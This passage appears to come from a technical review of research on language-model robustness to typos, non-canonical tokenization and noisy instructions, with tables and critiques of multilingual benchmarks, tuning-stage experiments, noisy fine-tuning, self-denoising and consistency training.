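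Going from no worked examples to three raised the scores of Gemma and Qwen, but the gap between clean and misspelled items stayed nearly the same. In PromptBench, by contrast, three examples reduced the harm considerably. The likely reason for the difference is that PromptBench damages the instruction, which a model can work out from examples. MulTypo damages the question itself, and examples of other questions don't help a model work out what a misspelled word was meant to be.

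### Differences between languages

These are the drop rates at a typo rate of 10%, for the eight languages that at least three of the datasets cover. A negative figure means that the score rose:

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
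| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |

Liu, Zhao and colleagues write that English was among the most robust languages in all three model families, and that models handle typing errors better in languages that are common in their training data and use the Latin script. The first claim is wrong for Qwen, which lost a larger share of its performance in English than in German, French, Russian or Arabic. The second claim holds as a rough tendency.

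The tasks also differed between languages. Greek had no mathematics or exam questions, so its average leaves out the task most affected by typos, while Bengali's average leaves out the least affected task because it had no inference items. These omissions must explain some of the gap between the two languages. OLMo probably lost little in Bengali because its clean score was only 20.3. A fair ranking of the languages would use only the tasks they all share.

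Translation gives a cleaner comparison because the task is available in every language. Models were better at translating misspelled English into other languages than at translating misspelled text in other languages into English. The difference was clearest for languages with less common scripts, such as Armenian and Georgian.

MulTypo doesn't cover writing systems in which software converts keystrokes into characters. People often type Japanese in Roman letters, and one slip can turn a whole word into a meaningless string. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, give the example of typing "sanak" for "sanka" (participation). They tested 11 models on 384 multiple-choice questions. Swapped and wrong keys consistently lowered accuracy, while choosing the wrong word with the same sound, such as "oxidation" for "participation",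 did little harm. However, the program could substitute a same-sounding word only in questions that contained a word from a prepared list, which weakens this comparison.

Korean typists enter letters called jamo, which combine into syllable blocks. Missing the last letter of "gam" leaves "ga", another ordinary syllable, so nothing marks it as an error. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, put such errors into 35,030 exam questions. Four tuned models all lost more accuracy as the error rate rose, up to 10.0 points when errors affected a quarter of the syllables. Deleting spaces hardly affected accuracy. Correcting the text first did not reliably fix the problem. Given one badly damaged question about accounting information, a Korean correction model produced a fluent sentence that no longer mentioned accounting.

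### MulTypo on newer models

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, ran MulTypo on four tuned models, including GPT-5.2. They didn't test base models. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and on IFEval, where a program checks whether a reply obeys instructions such as a minimum length:

| Model | MMLU, clean | MMLU, 10% typos | MMLU, 70% typos | IFEval, clean | IFEval, 70% typos |
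|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 80.8% | 78.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 81.6% | 77.3% | 74.7% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 68.6% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2% | 58.7% | 50.1% | 56.0% | 37.7% |

Typos at a realistic rate lowered GPT-5.2's score on exam questions by less than a point, and even the 70% rate lowered it by only 4.9. Llama's clean score is suspect because it is identical to Qwen's and no other model's score falls so sharply at the first step. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as a beginner in English might write them, adding 10% typos lowered Llama's score by about 1 point, compared with 10 for the original wording.

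The rewriting lowered scores far more than the typos did. It cut GPT-5.2's MMLU score by about 15 points on average over eight language backgrounds. Typos at the 70% rate then cut it by another 4.4 points, nearly as much as they had with standard English. Scores may be higher for questions written by real learners, because the researchers simulated only the lowest level of English, and an automatic rewrite into such simple language can lose details that the question needs.

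GPT-5.2 lost 25.5 points on IFEval against Qwen's 13.3, and its drop rate was also higher, at 33% against 23%. Part of this may come from the scoring. Some IFEval prompts ask for a particular word in the reply, and a model that copies a misspelling of that word will fail the check. On AlpacaFarm, where GPT-4o compares each reply with a reference answer, GPT-5.2 won 92.2% of comparisons with clean prompts and 91.4% at the 70% rate. That test may be too lenient, since a reply can get noticeably worse and still beat the reference.

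## Unusual tokenization: a case where instruction tuning creates robustness

The comparisons so far leave it unclear whether tuning makes a model better or worse at handling misspelled prompts. The effect of tuning is much clearer for a related change, unusual tokenization, in which researchers keep every letter of a prompt and change only how they split it into tokens. A person would see the same text, but the model receives a sequence unlike those in its training data.

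Unusual tokenization isolates one effect of a misspelling, since a typo usually breaks a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces as well as changing the letters.

### One text, many splits

Suppose a tokenizer's vocabulary contains "cat", "at" and the single letters. The word "cat" can be one token, or "c" and "at", or "c", "a" and "t". The tokenizer always picks the same split, called the canonical tokenization. If every word in an eight-word question had three possible splits, there would be 3⁸, or 6,561, ways to tokenize the question, and the model would normally receive only one of them.

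In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Zheng, Liu and colleagues gave models two kinds of non-canonical input. One cut the text into single characters. The other chose a random split of each canonical token, with every possible split equally likely. A simple coin toss at each step would not achieve this, because it would pick the whole word "cat" half the time. They therefore counted the possible splits first. Let *W(i)* be the number of ways to finish a word of *n* letters once the first *i* letters are covered, so that *W(n)* = 1. Then

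$$W(i) = \sum_{j} W(j), \qquad P(i \to j) = \frac{W(j)}{W(i)}$$

where the sum covers every position *j* at which a valid token starting after letter *i* could end. For "cat", *W(0)* is 3 and *W(1)* is 2. The program takes "cat" whole with probability 1/3 and "c" with probability 2/3, then chooses equally between "at" and "a". Each of the three splits comes out with probability 1/3. Random splitting therefore leaves some words intact, while splitting into characters leaves almost none.

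### How much tuned models lose

Zheng and colleagues tested three tuned models on 20 benchmarks, 11 of them multiple choice and nine with written answers. They reported the share of the normal score that each model kept, which is 100% minus the drop rate:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters | Single characters, multiple choice | Single characters, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
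| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 59.2% | 65.4% |

Qwen's result is remarkable for a model that had practically never seen English text in this form. OLMo did much worse. Its score on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters. Guessing would score about 25%. In general, the more pieces the text was split into, the more the models' scores fell.

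All three models kept more of their score on short answers than on multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because the models write their replies in normal tokens. By the time a model reaches a short answer, it has some ordinary text to build on, whereas on multiple choice it has to give the letter immediately. The difference is only a few points and varies a lot between benchmarks, but guessing raises multiple-choice scores, so the real difference may be larger.

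The short-answer group includes one test with open-ended questions, AlpacaEval. A language model compared each model's reply to the character-split instruction with its reply to the normal one, so a win rate of 50% would mean that splitting did no damage. Qwen's replies to the split instructions won 48.2% of the time and Llama's won 42.5%. OLMo's were clearly worse than its replies to the normal instructions, but still won 38.7% of the time.

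An unusual split can even help. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised the model's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

### Before and after each stage of tuning

To find out where this robustness comes from, Zheng and colleagues tested public checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, a tuned version of Llama 3.1. Each has a base model, an SFT version, a DPO version and a final version, which had also gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The models answered AlpacaEval instructions split into single characters, and the researchers scored the replies in three ways:

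- Spelling is the share of words that appear in a list of the 10,000 most common English words. Even good text scores below 1, because it contains names and rarer words.
- Grammaticality is 1 minus the number of grammatical mistakes per word, as counted by a checking program. A reply with a spelling score below 0.5 gets zero, so the two measures overlap.
- The win rate compares the reply with the same model's reply to the normal instruction, as before. Only this measure takes account of whether the reply answers the question.

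The base models did poorly, scoring at best 0.317 on spelling and 0.260 on grammaticality. When a user who liked hosting guests asked for a recipe, one base model began its reply "I aam glade tio hear" and continued in the same way. The reply did mention having guests at home, so the model had evidently processed part of the request correctly. The tuned models did far better on all three measures, and much of the improvement came with SFT alone.

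This comparison follows the same model through each stage, which most studies of misspelling could not do. The two families aren't entirely independent, though, because the Allen Institute for AI tuned both with much the same recipe.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested OLMo 2 7B at the same stages on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They gave the model up to 150 random splits of each problem and recorded how often its program failed. The failure rate fell sharply with SFT, fell further with DPO and hardly changed at the last stage.

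However, the failure rate on normally tokenized problems also fell, and Jain and colleagues conclude that robustness to splitting follows general ability rather than being a separate skill. Their measure makes the two hard to tell apart, since a program can fail whether the model misread the split text or could not have solved the problem anyway. The spelling scores are better evidence that tuning has a specific effect on robustness to unusual tokenization. Base models normally spell well, so their misspelled replies must come from the unusual input, not a general lack of ability.

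### Which part of fine-tuning matters

SFT changes several things at once. Zheng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model, on a set of instructions and responses, and repeated the training with one feature changed each time. They tested every version on character-split text:

| Change to the training | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Fluent replies, spelling 0.786 |
| The loss counts the instruction as well as the response | Still fluent |
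| Plain "Question:" and "Answer:" labels replace the chat markers | Still fluent |
| Nothing separates the instruction from the response | Spelling 0.070 |
| The "instruction" is really the opening of the response | Spelling 0.181 |

The model needed training examples in which one text ends, a marker follows, and a different kind of text begins. In the last row, the markers were present but the text on both sides came from the same document, so the model learned to continue in the style of the preceding text. The second row shows that leaving the instruction out of the loss, as SFT normally does, didn't matter here. The special chat markers didn't matter either, since ordinary labels worked as well.

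The fourth row is harder to interpret. Without a marker, it is unclear where the instruction ends, and a model may continue writing the instruction. The experiment also used only one small model and one dataset, so what mattered here may not matter in every recipe.

Instruction tuning doesn't guarantee robustness. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, an early instruction-tuned model. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, no better than guessing, when the text was tokenized into single characters. Larger models seem to be more robust, as the tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points respectively.

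A model fine-tuned on a narrow task can also be fragile. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B on word puzzles, such as which of four words ends in "o". It got 94.0% right with normal tokens and 29.8 points less when the text was split into tokens at random. When they searched for the most harmful split of each puzzle, accuracy fell to 6.1%. Training on randomly split puzzles removed the loss from random splits, and the best version still got 69.6% right on the splits found by the search. These puzzles are about letters, so the way a word is divided may matter more than usual. Steger and colleagues don't report how the model performed on split puzzles before fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the weakness.

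### Understanding the words but copying the mistakes

Zheng and colleagues propose that base and tuned models both understand split text but treat it as full of misspellings. A base model continues a document in the same style, so it produces misspellings too, while a tuned model has learned to write a clean response whatever the instruction looks like.

They tested both halves of this explanation on the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 common words. In the first test, the model had to repeat a word split into characters, correcting any typos. The base model got 90.8% right and the tuned one 92.0%. In the second, the model was given a correct word split into characters, such as "farmer", and a misspelled word in normal tokens, such as "farme", and had to pick the misspelled one. The base model got 48.2% right and the tuned one 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

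The first result is strong evidence that the base model can recover the words, and other experiments support this. Steger and colleagues gave the same base model ten worked examples and then multiple-choice questions with random splits, and took the option with the highest probability as its answer. Its scores on six general benchmarks fell by between 1.9 and 7.4 points. On ARC-Easy, for instance, its score fell from 78.1% to 71.3%. The model didn't have to write anything in this test, so it could not copy any mistakes.

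This ability seems to develop during pretraining. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo 2 7B a passage split into tokens at random, followed by the same passage in normal tokens, and measured how well it predicted the second copy. In the tuned model, the average negative log-probability per token fell from about 2.5 without the first copy to 0.06 with it, which corresponds to a rise in typical token probability from 8% to 94%. Pretraining checkpoints also predicted the passage better after the split copy, and the improvement grew as training went on.

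Learning to do this also helps with ordinary text, because tokenizers split rare words. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes how a model passes information from the earlier pieces of such a word to the last one, then retrieves a representation of the whole word. Yang, Yang and colleagues found a similar process in tuned models reading single characters. When they blocked information from passing between a word's letters in the early layers, the models recovered fewer words and answered fewer questions correctly. Removing the recovered word from the model's internal states in the early layers also lowered accuracy, which suggests that the model relies on the whole word rather than reasoning directly from the letters.

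The second test is weaker evidence. A model that treated both words as misspelled would score 50%, but so would one that treated both as correct or one that could not do the task. A control with both words in normal tokens would help distinguish these possibilities. The tuned model's score of 55.8% is also slightly better than chance, since the standard error with 500 words is about 2.2 points.

Another possible reason for the base models' strange spelling is that, after reading single characters, they go on to write in single characters, and they have had little practice at spelling words that way. They would then be imitating the tokens rather than supposed misspellings. Checking which tokens they produced would settle this. In both accounts, the base models fail because they imitate their input, and instruction tuning stops them from doing so.

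### What this predicts for real misspellings

If the explanation is right, a base model should tend to answer a misspelled open question in the same careless style, while a tuned model should write normally. This difference should grow with the number of typos and the length of the answer. It should mostly disappear when the answer is a single letter, or when the prompt contains worked examples with clean answers for the base model to imitate.

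This may be one reason MulTypo found no clear advantage for tuned models. The worked examples in its main tests had clean answers, so even a base model could imitate them.

TREvaL is a better test of the prediction because it used open questions and long answers, but its results are mixed. With the heaviest misspelling, Alpaca had a lower drop rate than Llama-7B, as predicted, but the chat version of Llama-2-7B had a higher drop rate than the base model. POSIX found that tuned models are more sensitive to misspellings, which is consistent with the explanation because a fluent reply can still change with every typo.

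A fluent reply can also be wrong, like Beaver's sentence about a village called Vejonica. That reply would score well on spelling and grammaticality, and only the win rate could reflect the mistake. Tuning may therefore preserve the style of an answer much more than the model's understanding of the question.

The analogy between splits and typos has other limits. A model can recover a split word exactly because all its letters are there in order, but a misspelled word has lost some information, so the model has to guess what the writer meant. Real typos also affect only a few words in most prompts, which leaves plenty of normal text for a base model to imitate. Common typos appear often on web pages, so models see them during pretraining, whereas they never see unusual splits. None of these results apply to swapped words and synonyms, which rarely break up tokens.

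Jain and colleagues compared typos with random splits on HumanEval, using the tuned OLMo 2 7B. The model failed less often with typos, even at the same nominal rates. But the typos were confined to the written description of each task and lengthened the prompts less, so the splits were probably the heavier intervention, and the result doesn't mean that changing letters is harmless.

A fairer comparison would match the number of tokens. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* does this by comparing the typo "youneg", which is split into "you" and "neg", with the correct spelling split into "y" and "oung". Both versions have two tokens, so any remaining difference comes from the changed letters and the particular tokens. Testing both versions on OLMo 2 after each training stage would show how much of the benefit of SFT carries over to real typos.

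### Languages other than English

The results above come almost entirely from English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. These are the average drop rates:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
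| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's losses are about twice those that Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model in English. The tasks differed and the random splits came from a wider set, so language may not explain the whole difference. But English was also comparatively stable within this study, while losses were larger in languages such as Basque and Hungarian.

Longer prompts are not the only cause of the drop in accuracy. When Ghosh and Jyothi used splits with at most 5% more tokens than the normal text, accuracy on science questions still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian, but only from 88.0% to 87.9% in English.

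They report that models are more sensitive in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. The evidence from individual questions is uneven. In English, models were significantly more likely to get a question wrong after splitting if it had more tokens per word, even after controlling for whether they could answer it normally. The relationship was much weaker in Basque and Italian.

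Heavy fragmentation can make a model look robust. Qwen's tokenizer already cuts Telugu almost into single characters, so splitting it further changes very little, and Qwen's accuracy fell only from 42.7% to 42.0%. Gemma's tokenizer keeps longer pieces, and Gemma's accuracy fell from 44.8% to 36.0%. Ghosh and Jyothi left languages that were already this fragmented out of their main averages.

Qwen was more sensitive on short-answer questions than on multiple choice, the reverse of the English result. The difference was small for Llama, and Gemma lost more on multiple choice with single-character tokens. The advantage of short answers in English may therefore depend as much on the particular benchmarks as on the model's chance to write normal text first.

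Ghosh and Jyothi tested no base models, so it is still unknown whether SFT creates this robustness in other languages as it does in English. They did fine-tune Qwen further on English science questions, each repeated with up to 30 different splits. This made the model better at the task in every language, but no less sensitive to how the text was split. Its average accuracy across all the languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on normal text and from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly split text, while the drop rate stayed at about 8.6%.

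## Fine-tuning on noisy instructions

If a tuned model handles corrupted prompts worse than its base model, the cause could be tuning itself or the clean text in most instruction datasets. If the clean text is the cause, adding errors to the training instructions should restore the lost robustness.

### Wordings that were missing from training

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, found an early sign that tuned models depend on the wordings they trained on. They asked 36 graduate students to write instructions for tasks from MMLU and BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests. They then compared these with instructions from the models' own training data:

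| Model | Familiar wording | New wording | Absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 |
| T0++ 11B | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | 44.1 | 38.5 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1 | 43.9 | 5.2 |

The paper's text gives an average loss of over five points, but the losses in this table average 3.8. The losses varied widely. Alpaca 7B fell from 32.1% to 16.4% when it had to sort texts into several categories, while no model lost more than 2.2 points on MMLU.

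In a further test, Flan-T5 11B did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one, when both asked for the same form of answer. The model apparently used the instruction largely as a cue to the answer format. Sun and colleagues did not test base models, so tuning may have created this dependence or failed to remove it.

Fine-tuning on a narrow range of prompt wordings can still leave a model sensitive to rewording. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned models to label the columns of data tables. Models trained on only one wording often lost more than 4 points when the wording changed, and training on several wordings reduced the loss.

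### Adding noise to the training data

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, directly tested the effect of clean text. They tuned each of four base models separately on five versions of the same 122,806 examples, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions perturbed and the responses unchanged. Each perturbed instruction was changed in one of six ways: removing its function words; shuffling, deleting or misspelling a quarter of its words; replacing a quarter with words predicted by BERT; or inserting about a quarter more words, also predicted by BERT.

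They perturbed the test instructions in the same ways. These are the scores on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, with worked examples that show the reasoning. Each cell gives the score with clean instructions and then with all instructions perturbed:

| Model | Untuned | Tuned on clean text | Tuned half on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7 → 54.9 | 66.8 → 50.6 | 67.0 → 54.8 |
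| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5 → 55.0 | 63.0 → 56.5 | 62.7 → 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.7 → 68.1 | 83.8 → 70.8 | 83.3 → 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.3 → 68.1 | 81.8 → 70.1 | 81.2 → 70.6 |

Qwen 7B's results match the clean-text explanation. Fine-tuning on clean instructions lowered its score on perturbed instructions by 4.3 points, and adding noise to half the tuning instructions recovered nearly all of that loss. In the other three models, clean tuning raised the perturbed score, and adding noise changed it by at most half a point. The gap between Llama 70B's clean and perturbed scores grew slightly after clean tuning, from 10.2 to 11.7 points, but only because its clean score rose more than its perturbed score.

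Even for Qwen 7B, the result depends on how the model has to answer. When Alajrami and colleagues asked for answers without reasoning, tuning on clean instructions raised its score on perturbed instructions from 14.5 to 43.2, and half-noisy tuning raised it slightly less, to 41.9. On clean instructions, the untuned 7B model scored only 31.0, and the untuned 72B model scored 26.4. Since the much larger model did worse, many of these failures probably came from the form of the answers, and tuning may have helped mainly by teaching the models to answer in the expected form.

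The published standard deviations cover three runs but are often 0.0 on clean instructions. Three separately trained models are unlikely to agree so closely, so the runs probably repeat only the testing. Qwen's loss could therefore be due to chance variation in a single training run. But all four versions of Qwen 7B fine-tuned on noisy instructions beat the version fine-tuned on clean ones when tested on perturbed instructions, by 1.8 to 4.2 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

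Llama 8B's clean scores are harder to trust because they showed no visible pattern as the share of noise in training rose (63.0, 66.0, 62.7, 62.9 and 66.2). The version tuned on clean text scored slightly higher with a quarter of the test instructions perturbed than with none. Llama 8B's scores on fully perturbed instructions varied by only half a point across the five versions, so they are a better guide than the size of the drop from the clean scores.

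On MMLU the differences are slight. With fully perturbed instructions, the models tuned entirely on noisy instructions beat those tuned on clean ones by 0.1 to 0.5 points in three cases. Llama 70B gained more, going from 71.4 to 72.8, and its score on clean instructions also rose by half a point.

These effects may be small partly because tuning on these datasets depends little on how the instructions are worded. Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words of every instruction in one dataset before tuning Llama 8B. The model scored 62.3 on the clean version of BBH, compared with 60.9 after ordinary tuning, a difference about the size of the standard deviations. It had evidently learned most of what it needed from the inputs and responses. The tuning was also light, adjusting only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) in one pass through the data. Heavier tuning on clean text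 might do more damage, so adding noise might help more.

The results are better evidence about damaged instructions in general than about typos, because misspelling was only one of the six changes and the main results pool them all. Several of the other changes can alter an instruction's meaning, as when BERT turned "the given paragraph" into "the previous paragraph".

### Scores that rise with more noise

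The GSM8K results contain an anomaly. Untuned Qwen 7B's score on these mathematics problems collapsed when a quarter of the instructions had noise, then rose as more did. If the mixed test sets combine clean and perturbed problems, their scores should lie between the two extremes:

| Share of test instructions perturbed | Reported score | Expected from mixing | Expected if clean problems all scored zero |
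|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.9 | 79.9 | – |
| 25% | 12.5 | 70.6 | 10.7 |
| 50% | 22.9 | 61.3 | 21.4 |
| 75% | 33.0 | 52.0 | 32.0 |
| 100% | 42.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

The reported scores are close to the last column, and the other models show the same pattern. Most likely, a fault in running or scoring the mixed sets caused nearly all the clean problems to be marked wrong. BBH shows no such fault, since its mixed scores are almost exactly those expected from mixing.

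Alajrami and colleagues don't explain the rise. The three mixed columns are best ignored. The fully perturbed column may be sound, but even then it doesn't support the clean-text explanation. Clean tuning lowered Llama 8B's score from 30.5 to 28.1, and half-noisy tuning left it at 27.8.

### When training on noise costs accuracy

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared clean and noisy tuning with a single kind of damage, random wrong characters. They tuned two Qwen2.5 models and tested them on sorting news articles by topic and film reviews by sentiment. Each cell gives the accuracy after clean tuning and then after noisy tuning:

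| Model and task | Clean text | 10% of characters wrong | 30% of characters wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news | 67% / 68% | 67% / 69% | 46% / 59% |
| 1.5B, reviews | 90% / 87% | 79% / 77% | 57% / 62% |
| 7B, news | 76% / 72% | 76% / 73% | 61% / 66% |
| 7B, reviews | 91% / 91% | 83% / 88% | 55% / 74% |

Clean accuracy fell by 3 or 4 points in two of the four cases, although the paper describes it as preserved. In those two cases, the noise-trained model trailed at every noise level up to 20% and led only at 30%. With 30% of characters wrong, about 83% of five-letter words contain an error. At 10%, about 41% do, which is still far worse than ordinary typing. A developer whose users make occasional typos could therefore lose accuracy by training for heavy noise.

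Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned finished models on pairs of clean and noisy text. At one learning rate, the models' outputs appeared steadier under noise, but their accuracy on real tasks fell to almost zero.

### Correcting the prompt first

Another approach corrects the prompt instead of changing the model. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) used an early form of this, in which the researchers masked words and the model filled them in. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, showed the model a few examples of corrected instructions and asked it to correct the next one. In an iterative version, the model corrects its own correction until nothing changes, up to five times.

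They tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large with three classification tasks. A search chose the most damaging typos (DeepWordBug) or synonyms (TextFooler) for each instruction. These are the drop rates:

| Remedy | Typos | Synonyms | Average reduction in drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% | – |
| Self-denoising | 1.6% | 13.0% | 41.7% |
| Iterative self-denoising | 1.5% | 12.5% | 44.3% |
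| Iterative, with a fine-tuned corrector | 3.0% | 7.2% | 59.2% |
| Majority vote over several rewrites | 3.7% | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| Aligning internal representations | 5.3% | 11.3% | 33.8% |

Plain self-denoising removed about four fifths of the loss from typos but only a quarter of the loss from synonyms. AdvGLUE's human annotators also coped better with typos than with synonyms. The fine-tuned corrector did best on synonyms, perhaps partly because it was trained on 2,900 pairs from AdvGLUE and PromptBench. PromptBench also supplied the test instructions, so the training pairs may have been unusually similar to them.

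Correction can also make performance worse. Agrawal and colleagues also tried replacing important words to make the instruction more predictable to a language model, which increased the average drop rate by 16.3%. A more predictable sentence may not be what the user meant. For example, the Korean corrector removed the reference to accounting from a question about accounting.

A developer needs to run the correction only once for a fixed instruction, but each user question needs at least one extra call to the model, and any miscorrection carries over into the answer.

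### Teaching a model which prompts are alike

Contrastive instruction tuning, or COIN, trains the model to represent equivalent prompts in similar ways. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, added this term to the usual loss:

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s(h,h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

Here *h* is the model's internal representation of an instruction with its input and answer, and *h*⁺ is the representation of the same example with the instruction paraphrased. Each *h*⁻ represents an example with the same instruction but a different input and answer. The function *s* is cosine similarity, and τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss falls as *h* becomes more similar to *h*⁺ and less similar to the *h*⁻ representations.

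Yan and colleagues started from Alpaca and compared COIN with ordinary further tuning on the same data. COIN's accuracy on altered instructions was 2.5 points higher on average. COIN used only paraphrases in training, but it also helped with typos and synonyms.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, proposed a related method called CoIPO, which compares the model's predictions instead of its internal representations. Take a noisy prompt *p′*, its clean version *p*, and a clean prompt *q* for another task. For each token of the correct answer to *p*, CoIPO minimizes

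$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{p'}\,\|\,P_p)-\mathrm{KL}(P_{p'}\,\|\,P_q)$$

where *P* is the model's distribution over possible tokens after each prompt, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. Training therefore pulls the predictions for the noisy prompt towards those for its clean version and pushes them away from those for the unrelated prompt.

Yang and colleagues compared both methods with plain supervised tuning on noisy prompts. The published averages include clean prompts. Averaging only the results for synonyms and typos gives these accuracies:

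| Model | Before further tuning | Plain tuning on noisy prompts | COIN | CoIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3% | 76.5% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.5% | 79.9% | 68.1% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 85.0% |

CoIPO performed best at every model size, but its lead over plain noisy tuning shrank from 6.6 points to 0.7. COIN made the 14B model worse than it was before tuning, even on clean prompts. This could be due to a weakness in COIN or a poor choice of settings, since Yang's team had to train COIN themselves.

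The 72B results also bear on whether training on clean text makes models sensitive to typos. Typos lowered the original model's accuracy from 84.2% to 71.9%, while the model with plain noisy tuning scored 84.2% with or without them. A general improvement at the tasks can't easily explain this, because accuracy on clean prompts didn't change. But Yang and colleagues didn't tune a version on clean prompts alone, so the robustness might have come from the extra tuning rather than the noise.

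### Rewarding the same answer

Consistency training makes a model behave alike across related prompts, often without using correct answers. In one common form, the model first answers a clean prompt *x₀*. Training then raises the probability of that same answer *y* for the altered prompts:

$$-\sum_{x\neq x_0}\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used consistency training to make models ignore flattery meant to win their agreement and text meant to bypass their safety rules. The method would also suit typos, with the correctly spelled question as the clean prompt *x₀*. It removes the need to collect answers, but it preserves any mistake in the model's reply to *x₀*.

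*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the training target from a majority vote. The model answers each question in 4 to 15 prompt formats, and if more than half the answers agree, training pushes the rest towards that answer. Otherwise, training skips the question. Over 11 datasets, agreement between formats rose by 11.6 points and the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, rose by 8.9. The method also improved results on formats left out of training. However, when most formats lead to the same wrong answer, training will reinforce it.

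Reinforcement learning can reward consistency directly. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) gives each reply a higher reward the more it resembles replies to paraphrases of the same question, and adds a reward for accuracy where a stored answer exists. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) combines a reward for similar information content with one for helpfulness. Some reward for quality is essential, because a model that gave the same bland reply to every prompt would be perfectly consistent. Overall similarity can also miss important errors. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* points out that two replies can be nearly identical but differ on a crucial name or conclusion.

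Varying the training prompts alone may be enough for some purposes. Nvidia found that early Nemotron models' scores varied by up to 15 points when the same questions were worded differently. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), the company then trained Nemotron 3 Nano on 25% standard instructions and 75% varied ones, and the gap roughly halved. The varied instructions differed in tone, wording, position and answer format, but were not misspelled.

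Whether a training method works may depend on the kind of noise. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) put distracting material around questions and found that supervised tuning did not meaningfully improve robustness. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer helped a little, and also rewarding the reasoning helped much more. A model can reach the right answer from memory without learning to ignore distractions, so rewarding only the answer doesn't reliably teach it to ignore them.

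### Ignoring too much

A model can pass a test of invariance by ignoring the prompt. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) describes this failure in robot-control models. On one benchmark, neither paraphrased nor nonsensical instructions reduced the models' success, because the robots repeated the same memorized movements regardless of the instruction.

Noisy instruction tuning could also teach a model to ignore words in the instruction. Suppose BERT replaces "shorter" with "longer" in an instruction to rewrite a paragraph, but the training response is still short. Training then rewards the model for ignoring the changed word. The tests used by Alajrami and colleagues would not reveal this problem, because they also keep the original answer after changing the instruction, so a model that ignored the change would be scored as robust.

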